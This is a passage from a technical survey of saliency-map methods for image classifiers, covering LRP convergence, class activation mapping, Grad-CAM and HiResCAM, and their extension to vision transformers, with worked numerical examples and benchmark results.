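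Real networks have a limited number of layers, and convolution slows the convergence because each filter covers only a small area, so signals at distant positions mix slowly. The pattern first becomes fixed within each area, and later layers can still make one area brighter than another. Sixt and colleagues ran simulations with random non-negative matrices of about the same sizes as VGG-16's layers, but without spatial filters. After seven multiplications, all columns of the product pointed the same way, to within rounding error.

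They then tested trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet photographs. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical maps. Methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Replacing the learned weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, separated the same two groups.

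In a third test, Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence directly by sending pairs of random signals down from a high layer and tracking the angle between them. Under almost all the modified rules, the signals became nearly parallel, with a cosine of at least 0.99. The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT did not have this problem. LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy. With α = 1 and β = 0, the median cosine came within a millionth of 1 even in a six-layer network.

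PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which did well in the earlier tests with suppressor variables, converged too. This may even be desirable for PatternNet, because it is meant to recover the direction of the signal in the data.

DeepLIFT escapes because it lets positive and negative contributions turn into each other. It tracks the two separately, but at each weighted sum it computes

new positive part = W⁺ · (positive part) + W⁻ · (negative part),

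where W⁺ and W⁻ hold the layer's positive and negative weights, and it treats the negative part in the same way. A negative contribution that passes through a negative weight becomes positive, as in ordinary multiplication. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the others.

### What the contrastive map retains

The contrastive version introduces negative values into the signal only at the top of the network. Sixt and colleagues say that this makes the map more class-sensitive but doesn't remove the convergence in the layers below. This follows from how the method divides probability.

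Let d be the difference between the "elephant" and "not elephant" signals just below the top layer. Each signal adds up to 1, so the entries of d add up to 0. (The exception is a class with no positive or no negative evidence, like the score 2h₁ + 5h₂.) If no walk ends early, every column of the product of the lower matrices adds up to 1. Once that product has fully converged, all its columns equal the same vector c, and the map is

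c · (sum of the entries of d) = c · 0 = 0.

A fully converged chain would therefore return an empty map. Whatever the contrastive map shows comes from the part that has not yet converged.

In the small network, the signal (1, −1) at h₁ and h₂ gives (−0.25, 0.25). If the same signal starts above ten added layers, the result is about (−0.00024, 0.00024). After scaling, the two pictures look identical, so a reader can't tell how little of the signal remains.

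The map left after subtraction can still be useful. On the difficult VOC07 photographs, subtraction improved the Pointing Game result by about 12 percentage points for both GoogLeNet and VGG-16, although VGG-16 has two more fully connected layers in which signals can converge. Rebuffi and colleagues compared the maps for VGG-16's most and least likely classes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The correlation was close to 1 at every layer for plain excitation backpropagation, while the contrastive version's was the closest to 0 of all the methods. This shows that the contrastive maps are sensitive to the class, but class-sensitive maps can still be inaccurate, as the example of class B shows.

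LRP also has a contrastive version. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found that LRP's maps did not distinguish between classes and proposed two ways to model the opposite of a class. Even then, the maps for similar classes remained similar.

### Replies from the defenders of LRP

Arras and colleagues argue that similar maps for different classes should be expected, because a network trained on ImageNet detects the same features whatever the class, and only its last layer weights them differently for each one. They think researchers may have overrated class sensitivity as a goal for such networks.

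The premise that classes share detected features is right, but the same feature can contribute differently to each class. Classes A and B use the same two hidden units, yet raising x₁ lowers one score and raises the other. The last layer determines which features count toward a class, so a map that hardly responds to that layer can't show which ones do.

Arras and colleagues also built a test in which a network answers questions, such as what colour a particular cube is, about computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 simple objects. The objects relevant to each question are known, so saliency maps can be checked against them. They found that LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 highlighted these objects especially well, and suggested that the convergence might become serious only in networks with very many layers.

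Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network that answered 93% of the questions correctly. They made 1,000 maps each for the right answer, a wrong answer of the same type, and a different question. The map changed considerably with a new question but hardly at all with a wrong answer. They explain that this network combines the question with the image features partway through, so the question alters the activations that the rule uses. The map can therefore highlight the right object even though it barely depends on the last layers. The similarity between maps for different answers counts less against the method because the evidence for "cube" and "sphere" would lie on the same object, but it does show that the map doesn't distinguish the two kinds of evidence.

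A more practical remedy is to use different rules in different layers. One common combination applies the basic rule to the fully connected layers and the positive-only rule to the convolutional ones. Sarpong and Commey write that such combinations are empirically more faithful than any single rule. Sixt and colleagues found that the combination made VGG-16's maps change when the weights were randomised, but mainly in the brightness of whole areas, while the detail within each area stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the maps still converged.

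The strongest evidence for LRP comes from blurring parts of the image. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the 30 highest-ranked patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the outputs of three modern networks fell. Several versions of LRP, as well as guided backpropagation, clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They also argue that strongly active features tend to dominate the output even after the layers above them are randomised, so a good map should keep some of its structure.

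These results show that LRP finds regions that matter to the prediction. They are weaker evidence of class sensitivity, because most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and a map of everything the network detects will usually highlight it. Sixt and colleagues give the same reason why the problem went unnoticed for so long. They accept that it may not matter in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features indicate the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

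## Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the ordinary gradient, unlike guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation, which change the rules of the backward pass. It stops at a late convolutional layer, where each feature map may have only 14 × 14 values. The result is a coarse map, usually of one or a few smooth blobs, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM is named after class activation mapping, an older method that works only in certain networks.

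### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that some networks compute the class score in a way that makes it easy to divide among positions in the image. These networks end with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average, followed by a single layer of class weights:

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ.

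Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), Z is the number of positions, and wₖ is the weight of feature map k for the chosen class. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it made little difference to accuracy. Changing the order of the sums gives

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ, where Mᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ.

M is the class activation map, and the class score is the average of its values over all Z positions. Each value divided by Z is therefore exactly that position's contribution to the score, relative to feature maps of all zeros. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part.

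Adding the feature maps at each position also removes some of the noise that suppressor variables cause. In the earlier two-channel example, gradient times input gave (4, −3), of which only 1 was signal. If two feature maps had these contributions at the same position, the class activation map would show only their sum, 1. Noise that the network cancels between different positions would still appear.

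The drawback is that many networks lack this structure. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from AlexNet and VGG, added a convolutional layer and global average pooling, and retrained both on ImageNet. VGG's first guess was then wrong for 33.4% of photographs, up from 31.2%. AlexNet's error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. GoogLeNet already had global average pooling, but they removed some of its layers to get a finer map (14 × 14 instead of 7 × 7), and its error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%.

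To locate objects, Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected region in which the map exceeded 20% of its maximum. With five guesses per photograph, the modified GoogLeNet had a localisation error of 43.0%, compared with 50.6% for the gradient method on the original GoogLeNet. Replacing average pooling with max pooling raised the error to 45.3%. They explain that average pooling trains the network to respond to every distinctive part of an object, because its output depends on the whole map and not only on the strongest response.

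### From class weights to gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted similar maps from existing networks, without retraining. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and choose a convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every value in that layer's feature maps.
3. Average the derivatives over each feature map to get a single weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
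4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative values to zero: Lᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

In a network with global average pooling, the derivative with respect to each value of feature map k is wₖ/Z, so their average, αₖ, is also wₖ/Z. The Grad-CAM map is then the class activation map with its negative values removed, apart from a constant factor that disappears when software scales the heatmap. Many common networks have this structure, including ResNets and DenseNets. VGG-16 does not, because it has three fully connected layers after its convolutional layers.

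Removing the ReLU in step 4 raised the localisation error for a single guess from 59.7% to 75.0%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that negative values tend to mark other objects in the picture. Reversing the sign of the gradient before averaging highlights those objects instead, and they suggest using this to find regions whose removal would make the network more confident.

The Grad-CAM paper also reports results for other backward rules. DeconvNet's rule raised the localisation error to 84.0%. The guided backpropagation rule lowered it slightly, to 59.1%, but made the maps less class-sensitive. That loss of sensitivity hardly affects the localisation error because most ImageNet photographs show only one class.

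### Guided Grad-CAM

On a 14 × 14 grid, each value covers 16 × 16 pixels of a standard 224-pixel image. The map can show where the cat is, but not whether its stripes matter. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore enlarge the Grad-CAM map and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the map from guided backpropagation. For the class "tiger cat", the product shows the animal's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog beside it.

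Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for every class, so almost all the class sensitivity of the product comes from Grad-CAM, which acts as a mask. The mask can hide the dog, but it can't show which of the cat's features distinguish a tiger cat from other cats, since the detail inside the mask still comes from guided backpropagation. It also can't correct a wrong sign in that detail, because its values are never negative.

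### The original evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation on ImageNet with VGG-16, allowing one guess per photograph. As in the 2013 contest, misclassified photographs count as errors wherever the box is drawn. The last column leaves them out, which makes it a better measure of the maps. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Localisation error | Misclassified | Wrong box, if correctly labelled |
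| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 61.1 | 30.4 | 44 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 70.9 | 30.4 | 58 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.5 | 30.4 | 38 |
| Class activation mapping (retrained network) | 57.2 | 33.4 | 36 |

Grad-CAM had the lowest overall error. Class activation mapping drew slightly better boxes, but its retrained network misclassified more photographs. The poor result for contrastive excitation backpropagation fits the earlier finding that it marks only the most distinctive part of an object. Grad-CAM also outscored it, 70.6% to 60.3%, in a version of the Pointing Game where a method can use its map to reject labels for objects that are not in the picture.

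To test class sensitivity, the researchers chose photographs containing two kinds of object and showed 43 online workers a saliency map for one of the two classes. The workers named the right class 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so guided backpropagation did not help the workers, and they were still wrong almost 40% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM.

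Another 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for photographs that both had labelled correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores meant VGG-16 seemed more reliable, their ratings averaged 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The more accurate network had the better-looking maps here, but Bhusal and colleagues later found that students trusted less accurate networks with cleaner maps.

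To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch of each photograph at a time and recorded how the class score changed. They compared these changes with each saliency map using rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the regions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over 2,510 photographs, the average correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.220 for contrastive excitation backpropagation, 0.208 for class activation mapping and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods. It did score higher than the older methods in this test, but a correlation of 0.254 is low, and its lead over contrastive excitation backpropagation was small. The changes in class score also depend on patch size, so they are an imperfect reference.

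Their best-known example is a classifier that distinguishes doctors from nurses, trained on 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It classified 82% of a more balanced test set correctly. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added pictures of male nurses and female doctors, keeping the total for each class the same, and accuracy rose to 90%. The new network's maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

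The researchers used the maps to find a real problem, which is what engineers want from such maps. The higher accuracy is weaker evidence that the maps were faithful, because balancing the data would probably have improved accuracy regardless of what the maps highlighted.

### One weight for a whole feature map

Averaging the derivatives makes no difference when they are equal at every position, but otherwise it can highlight positions that the network doesn't use. For example, a layer might have a single feature map with two positions, both with an activation of 4. If the rest of the network is one linear layer with a weight of 2 for the first position and 0 for the second, the score is 2 × 4 + 0 × 4 = 8, and the second position has no influence on it.

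The gradient is (2, 0), which describes the network correctly. Grad-CAM replaces both derivatives with their average, 1, and multiplies this by the activations. The result is (4, 4), so the unused position looks as important as the one that produced the whole score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed a version without the averaging:

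Hᵢⱼ = Σₖ (∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ) · Aᵏᵢⱼ.

HiResCAM then applies the same ReLU and enlargement as Grad-CAM. In the example, it gives (8, 0). The formula is gradient times input, applied to feature maps instead of pixels. Rebuffi and colleagues tested the same calculation under the name "linear approximation".

The table shows what happens with other weights, before the ReLU:

| Activations | Weights | Score | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
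| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 4) | (1, 1) | 8 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (2, 0) | 8 | (4, 4) | (8, 0) |
| (4, 4) | (3, −1) | 8 | (4, 4) | (12, −4) |
| (4, 1) | (2, −2) | 6 | (0, 0) | (8, −2) |

Grad-CAM gives the same map for the first three networks, although only the one with equal weights uses both positions equally. With weights of 3 and −1, the map shows evidence against the class as evidence for it. With weights of 2 and −2, the weights average to zero, so the map is blank even though the score is 6.

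The averaging alone produces these errors. Non-convexity can't be the cause, because the score in every row is a linear function of the feature map.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks with one fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer. The score of such a network is S = w·A + b, so its gradient with respect to the feature maps is w. The products in HiResCAM are therefore the terms that the network adds up to get the score, and the values over all positions sum to the score minus the bias.

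The guarantee applies only at the last convolutional layer of these networks. Draelos and Carin state that neither method has a guarantee at earlier layers or in networks with several fully connected layers. Saturation is one reason. If the layers after the feature maps computed the saturated score from the earlier example, min(A₁ + A₂, 1), both methods would return a blank map at (1, 1).

They compared the methods on the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, which would have made the two methods' maps identical. For each of the 20 classes, they measured the average distance between a method's maps and the locations the network had used. The distance was always zero for HiResCAM and between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM. The zeros follow from the proof, because the HiResCAM map defines the locations used in these networks. The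 Grad-CAM distances show that averaging also changes the maps of trained networks.

Grad-CAM's maps nevertheless matched the outlines of the objects slightly better than HiResCAM's. On a scale where 100 means perfect overlap, Grad-CAM scored 31.8 on the ResNet and HiResCAM scored 29.1. On the DenseNet, the scores were 29.4 and 28.9. Online workers who compared 250 pairs of maps found Grad-CAM's highlighted areas larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM more focused in 80% of comparisons and HiResCAM in 13%.

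Anyone choosing between the maps by appearance would therefore have picked the one that describes these networks less accurately. Draelos and Carin warn against treating overlap with the object as evidence of a correct explanation. Grad-CAM's maps can also mislead doctors. On some chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for lung findings, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### A network that cannot use part of the image

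Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested Grad-CAM on a network whose output could not depend on the bottom of the image. They removed the last max-pooling layer from VGG-16, which left feature maps with 14 rows. They then zeroed the weights connecting the bottom 9 rows to the first fully connected layer and kept them at zero during training.

The remaining 5 rows still depend on pixels below them, because each convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions. But the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, cannot affect the class scores. The trained network's top five predictions included the right class for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block.

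The researchers made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the blocked part. For one set they joined pieces of two photographs, and for the other they used the image generator DALL·E 3. They treated each map as a vector and divided the length of its blocked part by the length of the whole. The table gives the averages in per cent:

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
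| --- | --- | --- |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| GradCAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

These numbers are ratios of vector lengths, not shares of the map's total brightness. A uniform grey map would score 49%, because the length of a vector grows with the square root of the number of equal values in it. Grad-CAM scored lower than that, but any weight on the blocked part is an error. EigenCAM, which ignores the class score, scored higher.

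ScoreCAM and AblationCAM don't use gradients. They weight each feature map by how the network's output changes when ScoreCAM masks the image with that map or AblationCAM switches it off. Both still highlighted the blocked part, so gradients aren't the cause. Like Grad-CAM, they apply one weight to a whole feature map, including the part that the later layers ignore.

HiResCAM avoids this because the derivatives in the bottom 9 rows are exactly zero. It does so even though the network has several fully connected layers and so falls outside Draelos and Carin's proof. But when software enlarged HiResCAM's map, the blank area covered 61% of the image, although only 24% was blocked. The other 37% was blank even though it contains pixels that could influence the score through the rows above.

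A position in the last feature map thus corresponds to more than the patch of the image behind it. HiResCAM and class activation mapping can both divide the score exactly among positions in the feature maps and still give a misleading picture of which pixels mattered.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler network, which has one convolutional layer with ReLUs, max-pooling and one linear layer. They draw the weights at random from a normal distribution and set those for the lower half of the image to zero. With V filters, the average Grad-CAM value at any position is at least

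((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖.

Here h and w are the height and width of the feature maps, h′ and w′ are their height and width after pooling, τ is the standard deviation of the weights, and ‖m‖ is the norm of the image patch at that position. With more than 20 filters, the bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, and it is the same in the half that the network uses as in the half it doesn't.

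The positive average comes from Grad-CAM's final ReLU. In a random network, the weighted sum at a given position is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero. The ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem implies only that Grad-CAM doesn't tend to leave the blocked half dark, not that every such network's map is bright there.

It also covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer after the convolution. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify this partly by citing work in which some networks stay close to their random starting weights during training. Their experiment on a trained network is more convincing, although that network ignores an entire strip of the image, which few ordinary networks would do.

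### The airliner

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM on an adversarial example, a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat altered imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" fell to about 10⁻¹⁶. Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the correct animals.

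Selvaraju and colleagues take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. This is useful for finding the dog, but it could also mean that the maps are unfaithful to what the network computed, since the network's prediction changed completely and the maps did not show it. Nie and colleagues counted a similar result against guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed for the altered panda.

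We can't tell from the probabilities alone which of these interpretations is correct. They imply that the "airliner" score was about 46 points above the "boxer" score in the altered photograph. If the "airliner" score rose while the "boxer" score stayed the same, the dog would still contribute to the "boxer" score, and the map would be correct. If the "boxer" score fell because the network no longer responded to the dog, the map would be wrong.

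Scaling the heatmap hides how weak the evidence is. A better test would be to cover the dog in the altered photograph and see how much the "boxer" score falls. A map for "airliner" would be more relevant to the network's mistake, but Selvaraju and colleagues made maps only for the two animals.

### Why earlier layers fail

Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's localisation became steadily worse at earlier layers, even though their larger feature maps should give more detail. They attribute this to filters in those layers responding to small, local features. Rebuffi and colleagues add that averaging the derivatives discards class information that is needed at these layers.

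Suppose an early feature map responds to fur and has an activation of 4 on both a dog and a cat in an image. The later layers can distinguish the animals, so the derivatives of the "dog" score are 3 on the dog and −1 on the cat, while those of the "cat" score are −1 and 3. Each pair averages 1, so Grad-CAM gives 4 on both animals for either class. Multiplying each activation by its own derivative, without averaging, gives 12 on the dog and −4 on the cat for "dog", and the reverse for "cat". In the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM can still separate the classes if some feature maps respond only to dogs and others only to cats.

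Grad-CAM's best score in the Pointing Game with ResNet-50 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs was 90.3%. But at most layers it scored below 69.6%, the score for always pointing at the centre of the picture.

Rebuffi and colleagues also combined maps from several layers of VGG-16. On the difficult photographs, this raised the score for linear approximation, the calculation that HiResCAM uses, from 74.5% to 77.4%, but lowered Grad-CAM's from 74.0% to 67.8%. With only its best layer, Grad-CAM was about as good as linear approximation, so averaging the gradients did little harm to localisation at that layer.

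### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Recent variants change how they weight the feature maps, which layers they use, or both. PCG-CAM (2025) replaces the plain average of the derivatives with a weighted one. According to *SVD-Fusion CAM*, it finds the main spatial pattern in the derivatives and uses that pattern to calculate one weight per feature map. With the activations (4, 4), a single weight still gives both positions the same value, whichever one the network uses.

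Winsor-CAM (2026) combines Grad-CAM maps from all convolutional layers and limits extreme values at a user-selected percentile. It reports better localisation when earlier layers are included, which is surprising given Rebuffi and colleagues' results with VGG-16. Limiting the extreme values may help, but the two studies combine the maps differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

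SVD-Fusion CAM keeps different weights for different positions. It arranges the derivatives in a matrix G, with a row for each position and a column for each feature map. Singular value decomposition then splits G into a sum of patterns, ordered by size. Each pattern consists of one set of values for the positions and another for the feature maps. The method keeps one to three patterns and uses their sum, W, in place of the full gradient.

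The gradient G predicts how much the score changes when the activations change by a small amount ΔA. Using W instead of G changes this prediction by at most ‖G − W‖ · ‖ΔA‖. For Grad-CAM, W contains the average of each column of G, repeated at every position. *SVD-Fusion CAM* proves that Grad-CAM's ‖G − W‖ is at least as large as that of the single largest pattern, and that the two are equal only if this pattern has the same value at every position. In the example with weights 2 and 0, G is (2, 0) and Grad-CAM uses (1, 1), so the distance is √2, while a single pattern reproduces G exactly.

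By this measure, HiResCAM is the most faithful method, because it uses G itself and the distance is always zero. On real images, the five largest patterns together account for only 63% to 69% of the squared size of the gradient, so keeping three or fewer discards a large part of it. The reason to do so is better localisation, and the tests on PASCAL VOC 2012 reflect this trade-off. Insertion and deletion measure the predicted probability as pixels return or disappear in the order given by the map:

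| Method | Pointing Game (%) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCG-CAM | 86.3 | 0.793 | 0.399 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.0 | 0.837 | 0.361 |
| HiResCAM | 91.4 | 0.854 | 0.341 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 91.2 | 0.838 | 0.353 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 94.7 | 0.848 | 0.349 |

HiResCAM had the best insertion and deletion results, though its lead over two-layer SVD-Fusion CAM on insertion could be due to chance. SVD-Fusion CAM did better in the Pointing Game only when it combined the last layer, which has a 7 × 7 grid, with an earlier 28 × 28 layer. The earlier layer added 21.4 percentage points for objects covering less than 5% of the picture, but only 1 point for those covering more than about a third. Each position in a 7 × 7 grid covers about 2% of the picture, so a small object may fall between the centres of neighbouring positions.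 The developers estimate that the last layer is enough only for objects that cover at least about four positions.

They also ran the parameter randomisation test on the classifier's final layer. The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was 0.33 for Grad-CAM, 0.28 for the two-layer SVD-Fusion CAM, 0.27 for HiResCAM and 0.24 for PCG-CAM. It was 0.92 for LayerCAM, another method that can use earlier layers, so LayerCAM's maps hardly depended on the layer that determines the class. Yet LayerCAM had ranked second to the two-layer SVD-Fusion CAM in the Pointing Game on the same kind of images, brain scans with tumours.

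## Gradient maps for transformers

Grad-CAM requires feature maps with the same spatial layout as the image, and a transformer has none. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, a standard model, divides a 224 × 224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and collects information from the other tokens.

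The tokens pass through 12 blocks. In each block, attention passes information between all the tokens. The network computes a score for each pair of tokens, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and each token receives a weighted sum of vectors called values. Several attention heads do this in parallel. A small network, the MLP, then processes each token separately. Layer normalisation rescales the tokens before attention and again before the MLP. After the last block, the classifier uses only the class token.

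A convolution mixes neighbouring positions, but attention can combine information from opposite corners of the image in the first block. A token in a late block may therefore hold information from anywhere in the image, not just its own patch.

### Grad-CAM has no single definition

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list the choices that someone has to make before applying the method:

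- **Block.** ViT-B/16 has 12.
- **Feature maps.** There are six candidates in each block: the normalised tokens before attention, the attention weights, the output of each head, the normalised tokens before the MLP, the output of the MLP, and the output of the whole block.
- **Gradients.** The weights can come from the average gradient over the patch tokens or from the gradient at the class token.
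- **Heads.** Where there are several heads, software can add them up before or after the final ReLU.

To draw the map, the software then discards the class token and arranges the remaining 196 values in a grid. The choices of block, feature map and gradient alone give 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 combinations.

These choices can reverse a map. Suppose two patches have the features (4, 0) and (0, 4). With an average patch gradient of (1, 0), the patches score 4 and 0, but with a class token gradient of (0, 1), they score 0 and 4. The order of adding heads and applying the ReLU can also change a score. If two heads give a patch 3 and −3, adding them before the ReLU gives 0, and adding them afterwards gives 3.

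Wall and colleagues drew the maps for a photograph of a terrier that ViT-B/16 had labelled correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Maps from the last block could be nearly blank, because the classifier does not use that block's patch tokens and their gradients are therefore zero. Someone who tries several versions and publishes the most convincing one could support very different explanations of the same prediction.

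To find out what researchers do in practice, Wall and colleagues screened about 550 papers and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. They sorted these papers by what each gave as the basis for its method:

| Basis for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for convolutional networks | 101 |
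| A justification, or an earlier adaptation that the paper explicitly followed | 26 |
| An earlier adaptation, without saying whether the paper used it | 18 |
| Only a software library | 17 |
| No source | 13 |

So 149 of the 175 papers neither justified an adaptation nor clearly followed one. Some of them may still be reproducible from their code, since the audit covers what the papers reported. Even among the 13 papers that introduced their own adaptation, several did not specify exactly where in the network the features came from.

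The choice of blocks also affects how well a map scores. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) propose a signed map that multiplies each patch's value vector by the class token's gradient and its attention weight. On ViT-B/16, the map's overlap with the object was 0.37 with the last eight blocks, 0.28 with all twelve and 0.15 with only the last one. But in a test that removes patches, all twelve blocks did slightly better than the last eight (0.475 against 0.463).

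The method also softens the attention weights before using them. With the network's own weights, the overlap fell from 0.37 to about 0.11, so the higher overlap depends on attention weights that the network did not use.

### A benchmark across architectures

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that do well on convolutional networks also do well on transformers. They ran 13 methods on the convolutional ResNet-50 and seven transformers or hybrids, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured location, stability, faithfulness, how concentrated the maps were, and computing time.

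The table shows some of the results. A map succeeds in this version of the Pointing Game if its brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object, which a random pixel does 61% of the time. Sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, so lower values are better. EfficientViT-B2 replaces softmax attention with a linear form that takes less compute.

| Method | Pointing Game, ResNet-50 | Pointing Game, ViT-B/16 | Pointing Game, EfficientViT-B2 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 |
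| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 2.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 1.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 17.18 |

Rankings transferred only weakly between networks, with an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.35 on the Pointing Game. The networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not explain all of the differences.

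The box makes the test easy, so the researchers also measured what share of a map's brightness fell inside the object's exact outline, where a random map scores 0.18. No method exceeded 0.60 on any network. Grad-CAM scored 0.58 on ResNet-50, 0.56 on ViT-B/16 and only 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2.

Grad-CAM++ had a sensitivity of 17.18 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.19 on ResNet-50. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 images, the mean was again about 18, but the median was 2.03 and the highest value was 523. A few extreme images therefore account for most of the mean. The median is still about ten times the ResNet-50 value, so the instability isn't limited to those images.

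Nishankar and colleagues explain the extreme values by the way Grad-CAM++ weights each position:

α = D / (2D + T),

where D is a second derivative of the class score and T is a sum that involves third derivatives. If D is 1 and T is −1.99, the weight is 100, but if T is −1.98, the weight is 50. They argue that softmax attention across the whole image makes T more likely to cancel 2D. The results for other networks fit this. On Swin-B, where attention works within small windows, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM.

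The same rerun, which used different software, shows how much implementation matters. Grad-CAM's mean sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main test and 0.27 in the rerun.

The faithfulness results are harder to interpret. One measure changes 224 features at a time and correlates the resulting change in the network's output with their total importance in the map. Every method's average correlation was between −0.072 and 0.085 on every network, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods.

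This doesn't show that all the maps are unfaithful, because the researchers took the absolute value of every map before evaluating it. In the earlier suppressor example, gradient times input gave (4, −3), which correctly predicts that removing both features lowers the score by 1. The absolute values predict a drop of 7. The test can therefore rate a method poorly even when its signed contributions are exactly right.

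### How softmax and normalisation distort gradients

Softmax can hide a contribution when several tokens carry the same information. Suppose a token attends to three positions with weights 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The attention output is 0.98. Blocking the first position moves most of its weight to the second, so the output falls only to 0.96, but blocking both lowers it to 0.

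Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair and derive its effect on the gradient:

∂S/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

Here aⱼ is an attention score, sⱼ is its weight after softmax, and gⱼ is the derivative of the network's output score S with respect to that weight. If S is the attention output in the example, the derivative for the first attention score is 0.49 × 0.02 × (1 − 0) = 0.0098. The second position adds nothing to the sum because its value is the same. This is like the saturated score min(x₁ + x₂, 1), where either feature alone is enough. The researchers found self-repair in every input they tested, averaging between 65 and 1,200 times per input.

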